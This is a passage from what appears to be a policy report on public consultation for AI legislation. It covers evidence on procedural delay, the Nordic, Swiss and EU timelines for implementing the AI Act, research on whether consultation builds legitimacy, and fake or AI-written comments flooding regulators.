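The main statistical tests of whether procedure slows governments down come from the United States. Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, both at the University of Wisconsin, have tested McGarity's ossification thesis for more than a decade. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they analysed how long federal agencies took to turn a proposed rule into a final one.

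The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese, summarises the results. The data covered 14,495 rules, and the Yackees estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner than otherwise similar rules that didn't, and the same was true of the three other procedural burdens they tested. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the few rules that had already been stuck for a long time.

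An extra review is unlikely to save time by itself. The Yackees suspect that agencies give more attention to rules they know the White House will read, which would mean that this attention speeds the rules up despite the review.

Yackee and Yackee's next study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), is easier to interpret. It compares the rules that the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1975 with those it proposed from 1976 to 1990, when ossification is supposed to have set in. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed almost the same share of its proposals (nearly 88%, compared with nearly 89% before).

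But making rules took longer after 1976. Before then the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days, and afterwards only about 40%. The time needed to finish 90% of them rose from one year to two. The delay also depended on the subject. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but just under 60% of those on endangered species. Rules on endangered species involve complex science and a lot of politics, as AI rules do.

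The study can't count rules that agencies never proposed because they wanted to avoid the process, and it leaves out the work agencies do before proposing a rule. Richard Pierce, a law professor who defends the ossification thesis, also objects to the study's standard of comparison. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he argues that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that ossification is a serious problem by this measure.

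Evidence from the American states is divided too. Yackee and Yackee (2024), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and found that the agencies issue many rules and seem to do so quickly, though agency heads may describe their own agencies too favorably. *State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all 50 states published by the Mercatus Center, found that several procedural safeguards reduce the amount of regulation, with sunset provisions having the largest effect.

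None of this research isolates the effect of asking for comments, because notice and comment applied throughout. But the Interior Department was already publishing proposals and collecting comments in the 1960s, and it still finished most rules in under seven months, so consultation can evidently be fast. The later slowdown more likely came from what Congress, the courts and the White House added to the process, or from harder subjects.

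### The Nordic and Swiss timetables

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities and set penalties, so the Nordic countries had to write similar laws at about the same time. But Norway, which is outside the EU, first has to agree with the EU on how the Act will apply there.

| | Draft sent out | Time for comment | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denmark, first act** | 1 November 2024 | 28 days | Passed on 8 May 2025 |
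| **Denmark, second bill** | 16 September 2025 | 29 days | Planned to take effect on 2 August 2026 |
| **Finland, first act** | By February 2025 | At least six weeks, under official guidance | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| **Norway** | 30 June 2025 | Three months | Bill hoped for in spring 2027 |
| **Sweden** | 11 November 2025 | Just under 15 weeks | Inquiry proposed 2 August 2026 |

Denmark was the first EU country to pass such a law, as PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* reports, and it also gave the least time for comment. This is weak evidence for the critics of referral, because Sweden's comment period was not only 76 days longer than Denmark's first one but also began more than a year later. The Swedish inquiry handed in its report two months after the EU's deadline, so Sweden was already late before it asked for comments.

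Denmark was quick mainly because officials wrote a draft themselves and kept it narrow. The digital minister's statement presenting the bill, *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Olsen, 2025), describes it as a framework for supervising the AI practices that the Act bans. The ministry left high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for the second bill. The parliamentary committee recommended the first bill with only two amendments, both from the minister (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025). Parliament passed it just over six months after the draft went out for comment.

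Finland also split the work into two bills, the first of which dealt with supervision. The second, the Finnish government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen*, went out for comment in April 2025 and mostly concerns a regulatory sandbox. It amends a supervision act that parliament had not yet passed, so the draft leaves the act's number blank, and respondents had to comment on amendments to a text that could still change.

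Norway's delay comes mainly from waiting on the EU, and has little to do with the length of its comment period. *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) reports that the ministry received just under 150 responses and had hoped to have the law in force by late summer 2026, but the EU was then amending the AI Act and Norway's talks with the EU were unfinished. The government planned to send the EU's changes out for comment in autumn 2026 and present a bill the following spring.

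Most of the EU was also late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) reported that a week before the deadline, 21 member states had not submitted a national law and 13 had not announced their authorities. In September, Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) found that only two of the 18 countries it surveyed, Denmark and Italy, had a national AI law. Long comment periods probably explain few of the other countries' delays.

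Switzerland has moved more slowly still. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and told the justice department to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026. As of early December that deadline is weeks away. If the department takes until then, it will have spent 22 months on the draft. A consultation opened in mid-December would have to run until the end of March 2027, because the law extends consultations by two weeks over Christmas. Parliament's work and the referendum period would follow.

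### What hurrying costs

Denmark's first round lasted 28 days. *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024), a memorandum on the responses by the Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, lists 56 bodies that the agency consulted and 16 that answered. The association of municipalities was consulted but did not respond, although municipalities run much of the Danish public sector. Norway got about nine times as many responses, though its law was broader and its comment period was three times as long.

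The few answers were useful. Danske Advokater, an association of law firms, and the pension fund ATP both pointed out that it was unclear where the digital agency's powers ended and the data protection authority's began. The ministry responded by specifying which of the AI Act's bans each authority would supervise. It also explained more fully why inspectors might need to enter premises without a court order, and clarified that the government cannot instruct the supervisors in individual cases.

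The ministry refused to give the digital agency as much independence as the data protection authority has, because the AI Act doesn't require it. It also rejected the insurers' request for an appeals board.

One exchange suggests that respondents were reading fast. The trade association IT-Branchen objected that a clause let supervisors demand "all information" from a company, and wanted to limit this to "necessary" information. In reply, the ministry quoted the clause and underlined the word "necessary", which was already there.

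A narrower bill also limits what people can object to. Many respondents had written about high-risk systems. The ministry left those comments out of the memorandum because they belonged to the next bill, so the respondents had to make the same points again a year later. For the second round, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) offered respondents an hour-long webinar about halfway through, where they could ask officials what the draft meant. A webinar like this takes little effort to run and helps respondents make better use of a short consultation period.

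Sweden recently hurried the preparation of a much larger reform, which covers its whole criminal sentencing system. The Council on Legislation published a 129-page opinion on the reform in June 2026. Eriksson (2026) recounts the judges' complaints in *Lagrådet sågar beredningen av förslaget till nytt påföljdssystem*, an article on the legal news site Dagens Juridik. The judges called the time for referral remarkably short. They thought two years was too little for the inquiry, because the previous such reform, in 1989, had followed more than six years of investigation. They also said that the government's instructions had considerably limited how far the inquiry could examine the arguments for and against the changes.

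The Council advised against two central parts of the reform, though not the reform as a whole. One would have pushed courts to use the full range of penalties for each crime. The judges found its wording so open that courts would probably need a long time, and several leading judgments, to apply it uniformly. The other set out how to calculate a joint sentence for several crimes, and the judges expected it to cause lasting problems and unequal treatment.

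Courts are supposed to catch these kinds of fault when they answer a referral. A longer round might not have been enough, since the judges also blamed the instructions and the inquiry. But the case shows that when the early stages are rushed, corrections come late, from a panel of judges whose advice the government may ignore. Any new wording is then likely to reach parliament before most referral bodies have seen it. This is how the Swedish migration law of 2018 ended up with a paragraph that only one referral body had read.

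Thousands of companies and municipalities have to follow a vague AI rule before a court interprets it, and many of them will have bought or rebuilt their systems by then. Vagueness is less of a problem in a sentencing rule, because trained judges apply it and can settle its meaning through appeals.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The best-known attempt at a faster method is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It covers, for instance, how a developer should assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act.

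The Commission's AI Office first held a public consultation, which drew about 430 submissions, and then invited anyone with relevant expertise to take part in the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society organisations and public authorities joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The AI Office divided them into four working groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, served as chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs wrote the text, and the participants commented on it.

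The chairs published three drafts for comment. The first came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to respond. The second came out on 19 December, with comments due in mid-January, and the third on 11 March, with comments due at the end of that month. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

The code therefore took a little over nine months from the opening meeting to the final text, and the comment periods added up to about 60 days, or a fifth of that time. The Danish act took three months less, counted from the start of its comment period. The code was harder to write because it dealt with technical questions that nobody had regulated before, so it would be unfair to call it slow. But it saved little time on consultation, and probably could not have saved more, because a voluntary code is useless if the companies won't sign it. Most of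 the large developers did sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Model providers also had better access than other participants. They could discuss the drafts with the chairs in separate workshops, as well as attend the general meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained about this in April 2025. They said other participants could do little in the big online meetings except vote for the questions they wanted answered. Civil society groups also objected to the third draft, which listed risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, only as risks that providers could choose to consider.

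The AI Office had a case for the workshops, since only the providers know how their models are built and tested, and the code applies only to them. It had also promised to share minutes with the other participants. But minutes are a weak substitute for the written claims that a referral puts on the public record, because critics will see only a sentence or two of summary.

The workshops may not be why the providers got what they wanted. Some respondents thought the drafts demanded too much of companies, and the chairs may have had sound reasons to concentrate on a few severe risks. This is harder to check than it would be for a Swedish bill, because the code doesn't explain who asked for each change or why the drafters agreed.

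### Technical standards and the 2026 postponement

The AI Act relies even more on technical standards, which CEN and CENELEC are writing for high-risk systems. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies will nearly always follow these standards. A company that devises its own solution lacks the legal presumption that comes with a standard, so it has to justify that solution, at greater cost and with less certainty. The paper quotes the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who called standardisation "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

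To save time, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, and wanted them by the end of April 2025. As a result, the Act's rules on consulting a balanced group of stakeholders did not yet apply when the Commission wrote the request. Berendt and colleagues add that those rules are too weak to change much, since they only require participants to "seek" a balanced representation.

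According to the same paper, large international companies in practice do much of the work because they can pay for the experts. Civil society organisations and academics often attend only as observers. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The source is a position paper from an institute that wants more public control, but consumer organisations have made the same complaint. It is also plausible, because the process is long and technical and participants have to fund themselves.

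The standards were not quick either. They were still unfinished in November 2025, 30 months after the request, when the Commission proposed to postpone the duties that depended on them. By comparison, Sweden's Cybersecurity Act took 35 months, including the inquiry and the time in parliament. A European standard also needs its own consultation. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft, normally for twelve weeks, which is about as long as a Swedish referral.

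Parliament and the member states agreed to the postponement on 7 May 2026, according to Dansk Industri, the Danish business federation. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 8 July for its adoption and 27 July for its entry into force. The high-risk duties had been due to apply six days later, on 2 August.

According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, duties for high-risk systems in areas such as education, migration and critical infrastructure now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts in August 2028. The duty to label deepfakes still starts in August 2026. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in the article, considered the delay inevitable because nobody could have met the original timetable in practice.

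Europaparlamentet och rådet's *digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2026), the amending regulation, states in its recitals that late standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities and arrangements for checking systems had together made compliance more burdensome than expected. So slow national lawmaking contributed to the problem, and Sweden, with its late inquiry, was one of many countries responsible. But the standards, which were supposed to be quicker than legislation, were also late.

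The same regulation went from proposal to adoption in under eight months, which shows that legislators can move fast when they want to. It also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, which were not on the Act's original list of bans. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act was passed. The Bar Association had this kind of change to the Act in mind when it warned about the fixed reference in Sweden's proposed penalties clause.

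When the EU changes a law quickly, it creates more work for the countries and companies that have to apply it. Swedish respondents had commented on their bill by 23 February 2026, while the EU amendment was still under negotiation, and the EU changed the bill's timetable five months later. Norway decided to consult again on the changes. Companies that had not yet prepared for August 2026 got at least another 16 months, but others had already spent money to be ready by then.

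### Combining referral with faster methods

Most of the delays above came from slow drafting, unfinished standards and inquiries that started late. A government that wants AI law sooner should therefore look at these causes before it cuts the comment period.

Drafting is the obvious place to save time. Denmark presented its first AI bill 89 days after the comment deadline, while Sweden's cybersecurity bill took 499 days. Matching the Danish pace would have saved 410 days, about five times as much as abolishing the referral. Denmark had an easier task, with 16 responses to deal with and a much shorter bill to write, but even halving Sweden's 499 days would have saved about eight months. Officials could draft the uncontested chapters while the comments come in and leave only the disputed ones until afterwards.

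A full referral makes most sense for the framework law, since its rules on authorities, rights and basic duties are the hardest to correct. The government could pass the part that creates the supervisors first, as Denmark and Finland did, so that the supervisors can start hiring. But it should publish an outline of the later bills with that first bill. Otherwise respondents can't judge whether an authority is suited to tasks it will only get the following year.

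Technical annexes need a shorter procedure. Suppose the law requires developers of high-risk systems to test them by the methods in an annex that an agency may change. The agency could publish a new version, allow three weeks for comments and take another three to answer them, so a change would take six weeks. The drafters of the code of practice worked with deadlines of two to four weeks, so people can evidently respond at that pace, at least if they already know the text.

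However, short rounds favour organisations with spare staff, and companies have the most spare staff. A repeat round should cover only what has changed, as Norway's is meant to do, and show the old and new wording side by side. The agency should also write directly to those who commented last time and hold a session like the Danish webinar in the first week. If model providers get separate meetings, they should also have to put their claims in writing.

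A duty to review a rule achieves little if nothing happens when the agency misses the date, as the American air quality standards show. An automatic expiry date is harder to ignore, but if the results from the American states are a guide, it also tends to leave fewer rules in place. Automatic expiry would suit a test method that no longer measures anything, but it would be a poor fit for the right to appeal against an automated decision, because opponents could remove that right just by blocking its renewal.

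One solution is to let only the annex expire. If the agency fails to renew a test method in time, the method lapses, but the general duty to test the system remains in the statute. Companies then have to show in some other way that they comply, and that uncertainty would give them a reason to press for renewal. The framework law can have a review date without an expiry date.

Some deadlines will still have to be short. Switzerland already requires the authority to explain the urgency to those it consults, and Sweden could adopt the same rule with almost no extra work. The Ministry of Defence did this voluntarily in 2024, citing the EU's deadline in its covering letter. A good explanation would also include when the ministry first knew of the deadline. The Swedish government had known the date for its AI authorities since the summer of 2024, and a ministry that had to disclose this might find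 it harder to ask for answers in three weeks.

Swedish courts are unlikely to enforce such a rule, given their caution in the migration case. The Council on Legislation could comment on the reasons, since it already criticises rushed referrals. But it sees a bill only after the referral has ended, so its criticism mostly helps later referrals. The referral bodies could act earlier, while the ministry can still extend the deadline, if several agencies replied in the first week that they could not examine the draft in the time allowed.

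## Whether being consulted makes people accept a rule

A three-month comment period might be worthwhile even if it changed nothing in the text, provided that people who dislike the law accepted it more readily afterwards. Organisations and the public have to be considered separately, because an association that spent weeks on its response knows how the ministry treated it, while most citizens never learn that there was a referral.

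### What organisations get out of answering

*The Value of Participation* (Lundberg and Hysing, 2016) examines why interest groups respond to the Swedish remiss. The groups want to change the proposal, but they have other reasons too. They reuse their responses in direct contacts with politicians and in public campaigns. They also respond so that the government will see them, or continue to see them, as legitimate participants. Writing a response also makes an organisation work out its own position and get its members behind it.

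These motives help explain why groups keep responding to ministries that often reject their suggestions. A patients' association that has never discussed AI has to form a view on diagnostic software when it receives a referral, and it can use that view the next time a journalist calls. But the same motives make a response weak evidence that a group accepts the rule, since the group may be responding mainly to prepare its campaign against the bill.

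### The Swiss evaluation of 2011

The best evidence on how consulted organisations feel comes from *Evaluation der Anhörungs- und Vernehmlassungspraxis des Bundes* (2011), by the Swiss parliament's evaluation unit, the Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle. Parliament's oversight committees ordered the study after repeated complaints about short deadlines and about how officials chose participants and weighed their responses.

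The consultation act of 2005 originally had a second, lighter procedure alongside the full Vernehmlassung. For less important projects, a department or office could hold a "hearing" (*Anhörung*) and freely choose the deadline and participants. Despite the name, nearly all hearings took place in writing.

Andereggen (2012) summarises the evaluation in *Evaluation der Vernehmlassungs- und Anhörungspraxis des Bundes*. The evaluators collected data on 216 full consultations and 306 hearings, held over 80 interviews, surveyed officials and participants online, and studied seven hearings in detail. By law, four of the seven should have been full consultations. One of these concerned a treaty subject to a referendum, and another an ordinance that the cantons had to carry out. In the other two, officials had underestimated how much was at stake.

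In an online survey of 314 participants, Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle found that 70% considered the deadlines for hearings too short. The figure was 90% among bodies invited to every full consultation, such as cantons and national federations. Written hearings lasted 57 days on average. Participants also wanted to know what officials had done with their responses, but officials published at most a neutral summary after a hearing. In a third of the hearings checked, they had not published even that almost a year after the deadline.

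Much of the disappointment came from mistaking hearings for consultations. Over two thirds of those surveyed said the difference between the two procedures did not matter to them, and many had never noticed it. Their examples of bad consultations were often hearings that officials had run correctly. The participants had expected three months and a reasoned outcome, which the rules for hearings didn't require.

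Nearly 80% of respondents still thought hearings were important for federal decisions, and nearly 90% thought so of full consultations. But slightly under half said that the procedures, as officials ran them, made projects more acceptable. In the interviews, many participants said that changing the text mattered less to them than feeling that officials took them seriously. They felt this if they had enough time to respond carefully and officials explained how they had used the responses. The evaluators concluded that participants who feel taken seriously accept the result more easily, even if officials did not do what they asked.

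That is encouraging for referral, but it rests on what organisations said about themselves. The evaluators did not check whether those who felt well treated later complained less or complied more. Organisations that want longer deadlines also have reason to tell parliament that getting them would make them more cooperative.

In one of the seven cases, the agriculture office held a 48-day hearing on plant protection rules in 2010 and received 35 responses. Some contained useful corrections on how to enforce the rules, and the cantonal agriculture offices later responded well to the revised text. It is hard to tell whether they liked it because the office had listened to them or because it had corrected the rules.

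### What Switzerland changed

The oversight committee made five recommendations in September 2011, and the revised law took effect on 1 April 2016. Opponents could have forced a referendum, but the deadline passed without one, according to the *Vernehmlassungsgesetz* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2016). *Das revidierte Vernehmlassungsrecht* (Brunner, 2016) describes the changes from inside the Federal Chancellery. The revision abolished the separate hearings and requires authorities to justify shortening a deadline. Reports on the results must now devote a chapter to the cantons' views on implementation.

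Some of the old flexibility remains. Departments can open an optional consultation on lesser matters, and officials can still consult informally if a project is very technical or concerns few people. Some matters that once went to a hearing may therefore now be handled under even fewer rules.

Brunner also considers a consultation pointless if an ordinance only puts new numbers into a formula fixed by a higher law, because nothing is left to decide. This criterion is useful for deciding which changes to the technical annexes of an AI law need consultation. If the law fixed a formula for the computing threshold above which a model counts as risky, the yearly update would not need consultation, but a new safety test would, because somebody has to choose it.

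The reform addressed deadlines more fully than feedback, although receiving an explanation was one of the two things that made participants feel taken seriously.

### What the public thinks of a consultation

Researchers have studied the public mainly through survey experiments, which show people different accounts of how a decision was made and ask what they think of it. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 heads of companies a newspaper article about an invented EU rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The article had five versions, which all mentioned the costs to industry and consumers and differed only in whom the responsible agency had consulted. Respondents rated the procedure and the decision separately, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1.

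| Whom the agency consulted, according to the article | Citizens' rating of the procedure | Company heads' rating of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **A committee of business groups** | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **A committee of consumer groups** | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| **Anyone who wished to respond** | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| **A committee of both business and consumer groups** | 0.51 | 0.44 |

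Citizens thought no better of an agency that consulted only business than of one that consulted nobody. They preferred the mixed committee even to a consultation open to everyone. This supports inviting a balanced group, as long as people know who is in it. Company heads also rated the mixed committee highest, although its lead over the business-only committee could be due to chance. Only 4.4% of the companies approached took part, so their answers are weak evidence about industry in general.

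No form of consultation reliably changed citizens' acceptance of the rule itself, which averaged about 0.71.

Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran a larger experiment with 9,357 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about parliamentary hearings on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. Depending on the version they read, parliament invited business groups and "cause groups" (environmental or consumer organisations) in equal numbers, favoured one kind, or invited neither. The researchers also varied the decision, whether each side got what it wanted, and what most of the public thought.

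People judged the process about 20 percentage points less legitimate if parliament had invited neither kind of group than if it had invited both equally. The loss was 9.8 points if business groups dominated and 6.6 points if cause groups did. People objected more to business dominance, largely because they saw business groups as richer and less representative of society. Each of the three statements used to measure legitimacy gave similar results by itself, including one that called the process fair. This matters because another statement said that policymakers had taken the views of all relevant actors into account, which people could hardly agree with after reading that parliament had invited neither kind of group.

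An unbalanced hearing did as much damage even when the under-represented side got the policy it wanted. The process looked even worse when business dominated the hearing and won at the expense of the cause groups. So a ministry that consults mostly AI companies probably can't fix how the process looks by writing a strict law.

### When people dislike the result

Governments would most like a fair process to win over people who oppose the law, and in the Belgian data it appears to do so. Among the most right-wing citizens, who tended to like the packaging rule least, acceptance was 0.36 for those who thought poorly of the procedure and 0.80 for those who thought well of it. Among the most left-wing citizens, the gap was much smaller, with acceptance at 0.72 and 0.91 respectively.

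But people who like a rule also tend to approve of how the agency made it, so the relationship could run the other way, as Beyers and Arras acknowledge. Their figures suggest that much of it does. Across all citizens, rating the procedure at the top of the scale rather than the bottom went with a rise of 0.51 in acceptance of the decision. The mixed committee raised the rating of the procedure by 0.16. If approval of the procedure caused acceptance of the decision, the committee should also have raised acceptance by about 0.08 (0.51 × 0.16). The measured change was zero, give or take 0.04.

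Other experiments also suggest that the outcome matters. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found that people who got the decision they wanted considered it much more acceptable than people who didn't. But Rasmussen and Reher mention laboratory experiments in which students more readily accepted decisions about storing carbon dioxide underground if both industry and environmental groups had had a say. On the whole, consultation improves people's opinion of the process far more reliably than their opinion of the law.

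These results may not hold for AI. Most Belgians in the study liked the packaging rule, and Belgium has long negotiated with interest groups. Beyers and Arras expect that results might differ on issues where people hold strong moral convictions. Police use of facial recognition is probably such an issue, and someone who considers it mass surveillance is unlikely to accept it just because the ministry consulted a balanced list of stakeholders.

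### The public rarely hears about it

A more basic limitation of these experiments is that everyone in them was told about the consultation, whereas most citizens never hear whether stakeholders were consulted on a real law. In a pilot for the Belgian study, one version of the article did not mention consultation, and many of its readers complained that they couldn't answer questions about stakeholders. Beyers and Arras therefore rewrote it to state that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part, so the final experiment compares people who read about a consultation with people who read that the agency had left these groups out.

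Consultation probably protects a government from bad press more often than it wins praise. Few newspapers will report that a ministry sent an AI bill to 146 bodies. They are more likely to report that it consulted only technology companies, or that courts and agencies had warned against the bill.

Telling the public more about how a rule was made doesn't reliably make people accept it either. In the earlier experiments that Beyers and Arras review, explaining the reasons for a policy sometimes made it more acceptable, but details of how officials reached the decision mostly had no effect and occasionally made people more critical. That doesn't justify hiding the details, because they may have given people something to criticise. But a government that discloses its meetings with AI companies should do so to deter favouritism, and shouldn't expect to become more popular.

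Some citizens hear about consultations through organisations they belong to or support. Rasmussen and Reher (2024), in *Public opinion towards Interest groups*, found that people with ties to cause groups care more than others whether such groups are represented. If a consumer association accepts a rule and tells its members that the ministry listened to it, they may become more willing to accept the rule too, but this cannot happen for people who have no organisation.

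### Who is missing from the list

In the Swiss survey, 38% of participants said that officials had failed to invite them to a procedure that concerned them. In their case studies, however, the evaluators found that officials seldom left out a relevant body, and that when they did, it was mostly by mistake. For example, the farmers' union was missing from the list for the plant protection rules, but it heard about the hearing and responded anyway. For a hearing on visa rules, by contrast, officials invited only three bodies, all representing cantonal authorities.

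The survey could reach only organisations that had taken part in at least one procedure. Even among those without a permanent place on the list, 65% had a full-time director and another 15% had one who worked at least half-time. The remaining fifth were run by volunteers or had a smaller office. The most common difficulty in preparing a response was a lack of resources, which left too little time to write it and agree on it internally. If this was the main difficulty for organisations with paid directors, a support group with no staff will seldom manage to respond at all.

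Changes to Sweden's referral lists may also narrow the range of objections. Lundberg found that the lists came to include fewer conflict-oriented organisations and more consensus-oriented ones that help carry out public policy. An organisation that runs a service for the state knows how rules work in practice, but it may hesitate to criticise the ministry it works with.

An invitation doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. In *What kind of feminist governance*, Siow and Bullock studied how gender, race and Indigenous interests fared in the remiss between 2020 and 2025. They report that access and influence differed significantly among groups representing women, racial minorities, Indigenous people, and women within those minorities. They attribute this partly to the habit of treating each inequality separately. They also found that racial minorities and Indigenous people were often stereotyped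 or used as scapegoats in the process, even when they were invited to take part. This is a conference paper, and judgements about stereotyping depend heavily on how researchers read the texts, so other researchers should repeat the analysis.

The habit of considering one inequality at a time could do harm in an AI law. A face recognition system might make few mistakes with women on average and few with dark-skinned people on average, but many with dark-skinned women. A women's organisation and an anti-racist organisation might each check the figures for its own group and find nothing wrong. The ministry would have to ask about dark-skinned women specifically, or invite somebody who would.

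### People affected by AI who have no organisation

When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person seldom knows that thousands of others have had the same experience. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a system's design can hide the failures that would give people a reason to organise. Those who do organise need money and technical expertise, and often have no established way to object. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about decisions by AI companies, but a ministry that wants to consult the people affected faces the same problem.

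A citizens' assembly is one possible answer. The organisers choose ordinary people at random, whether or not they belong to an organisation, and usually adjust the selection to match the population. They give the members time to hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

Random selection is much better at representing the population as a whole than at including people from a small affected group. If 1% of people have been wrongly refused something by an automated system, a panel of 100 will contain one of them on average. It has a 37% chance of containing none and about a one in four chance of containing two or more. Panel members who haven't been wrongly refused may sympathise, but they will have to guess what the experience is like.

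AI companies have tried similar methods. Cohen and Suzor report that Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, and that Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. They doubt that such exercises disperse much power as long as the company sets the questions and can disregard the answers. They also warn that seeking consensus may hide disagreement, and that a majority may not recognise a threat that only a minority faces.

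A government could run an assembly more independently than a company can, but it could still restrict the agenda. An assembly on live facial recognition would be most useful before the government writes an inquiry's terms of reference. A randomly selected panel is well suited to weighing privacy against safety, and at that stage it could still advise against using the technology at all. The assembly would be a poor replacement for the later referral, because its members can't tell whether a municipality's software keeps the logs that a bill requires.

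A simpler method may work better for reaching affected people. The agency that uses the software usually knows whose applications it has refused. It could write to a random sample of those applicants, pay them for their time and ask what information they received and whether they managed to appeal. Someone other than the agency should analyse the answers, since any complaints would be about the agency itself.

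### Asking and then ignoring the answers

People who respond to a consultation that changes nothing have spent time on it without getting the outcome they wanted, so it might have been better not to ask them. *Going beyond dyadic consultation relationships* argues that consultation can improve legitimacy only if participants can influence the decision. The Swiss interviews suggest a slightly weaker condition, because participants could accept losing but wanted a real chance of being heard.

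Rasmussen and Reher's experiment comes fairly close to testing how the public reacts to consultation when parliament has already made up its mind, because it varied separately whether parliament invited the groups and whether they got the policy they wanted. The effect of one rarely depended on the other, so people seem to give parliament credit for inviting groups even if those groups then lose. But a group can lose after a fair hearing, and participants were not told that parliament had decided in advance. A direct test would tell some people that parliament had consulted groups after making up its mind, and tell others that it had consulted nobody.

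The evidence of harm is clearer for organisations. Swiss participants spoke of *Alibiverfahren*, procedures held only for show. Among their seven cases, the evaluators found some where it was clear from the start that the responses would change nothing. Several organisations, including cantons, said that they sometimes didn't feel taken seriously and so preferred to seek influence in other ways. Those ways are open mainly to organisations with good contacts. A canton or a large AI company can arrange a meeting with the minister, while a small charity can't, so a sham consultation may increase the inequality that referral is supposed to reduce.

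The evaluators did not compare these cases with projects on which officials had consulted nobody. Not being consulted would surely have annoyed the same organisations too. Probably, skipping a referral mostly damages the law in question, whereas a sham referral also gives people less reason to put effort into the next referral. Swedish agencies would still have to reply to it, but they could do so in a sentence.

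A ministry that has already settled the main question can avoid much of this by saying so. In the covering letter for the Swedish police bill, the government could have said that it intended to allow live searches and wanted comments on the conditions. A letter about a law supplementing the AI Act could list what EU law has already fixed. The Swiss experience suggests that respondents might accept this, since many were willing to meet even very short deadlines if officials gave a good reason. It also suggests that the letter should state the limits plainly, because few participants understood what the official term "hearing" implied. If nothing is open, the ministry should send the text for information only, so that agencies and associations can save their time for drafts they can still change.

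## Responses written and read by AI

When a ministry refers a draft law to an association, the association needs someone to study it and write an answer, and the ministry needs someone to read the responses. Language models make both jobs much easier. This helps a small charity with no lawyer to respond, but it also helps anyone who wants to send a ministry huge numbers of letters.

### Fake comments before language models

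The best-known fraud in an American consultation did not involve AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. An investigation by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

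Both sides of the net neutrality debate produced fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* recounts that the largest broadband companies secretly ran a campaign that accounted for about 8.5 million comments. About 7.7 million more apparently came from a single college student in California who opposed the repeal. Three of the marketing firms involved had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that those campaigns produced about a million fake comments in other rulemakings.

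The commission went ahead with the repeal, but it had proposed it before the comments arrived, so this is poor evidence that the fake comments worked. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, so repeating one many times should not give it more weight. Tran and colleagues left mass campaigns out of their study of AI rules because earlier research had found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. The Medicare campaign over Down syndrome was an exception. Mass comments do more harm by making it harder for officials to find the few comments they need to read than by influencing the rules.

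### What cheaper writing changes

Officials could cope with older letter-writing campaigns because the letters were copies of a template, and they had to read each template only once. A language model can turn one argument into thousands of letters that hardly share a sentence, so a search for duplicates no longer finds them.

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an AI model that is primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Weiss submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

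Researchers can estimate how common AI writing is in a large collection of texts by looking for shifts in word use, but this method can't identify which texts a model wrote. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. The share is presumably higher now, and consultation responses may differ from complaints.

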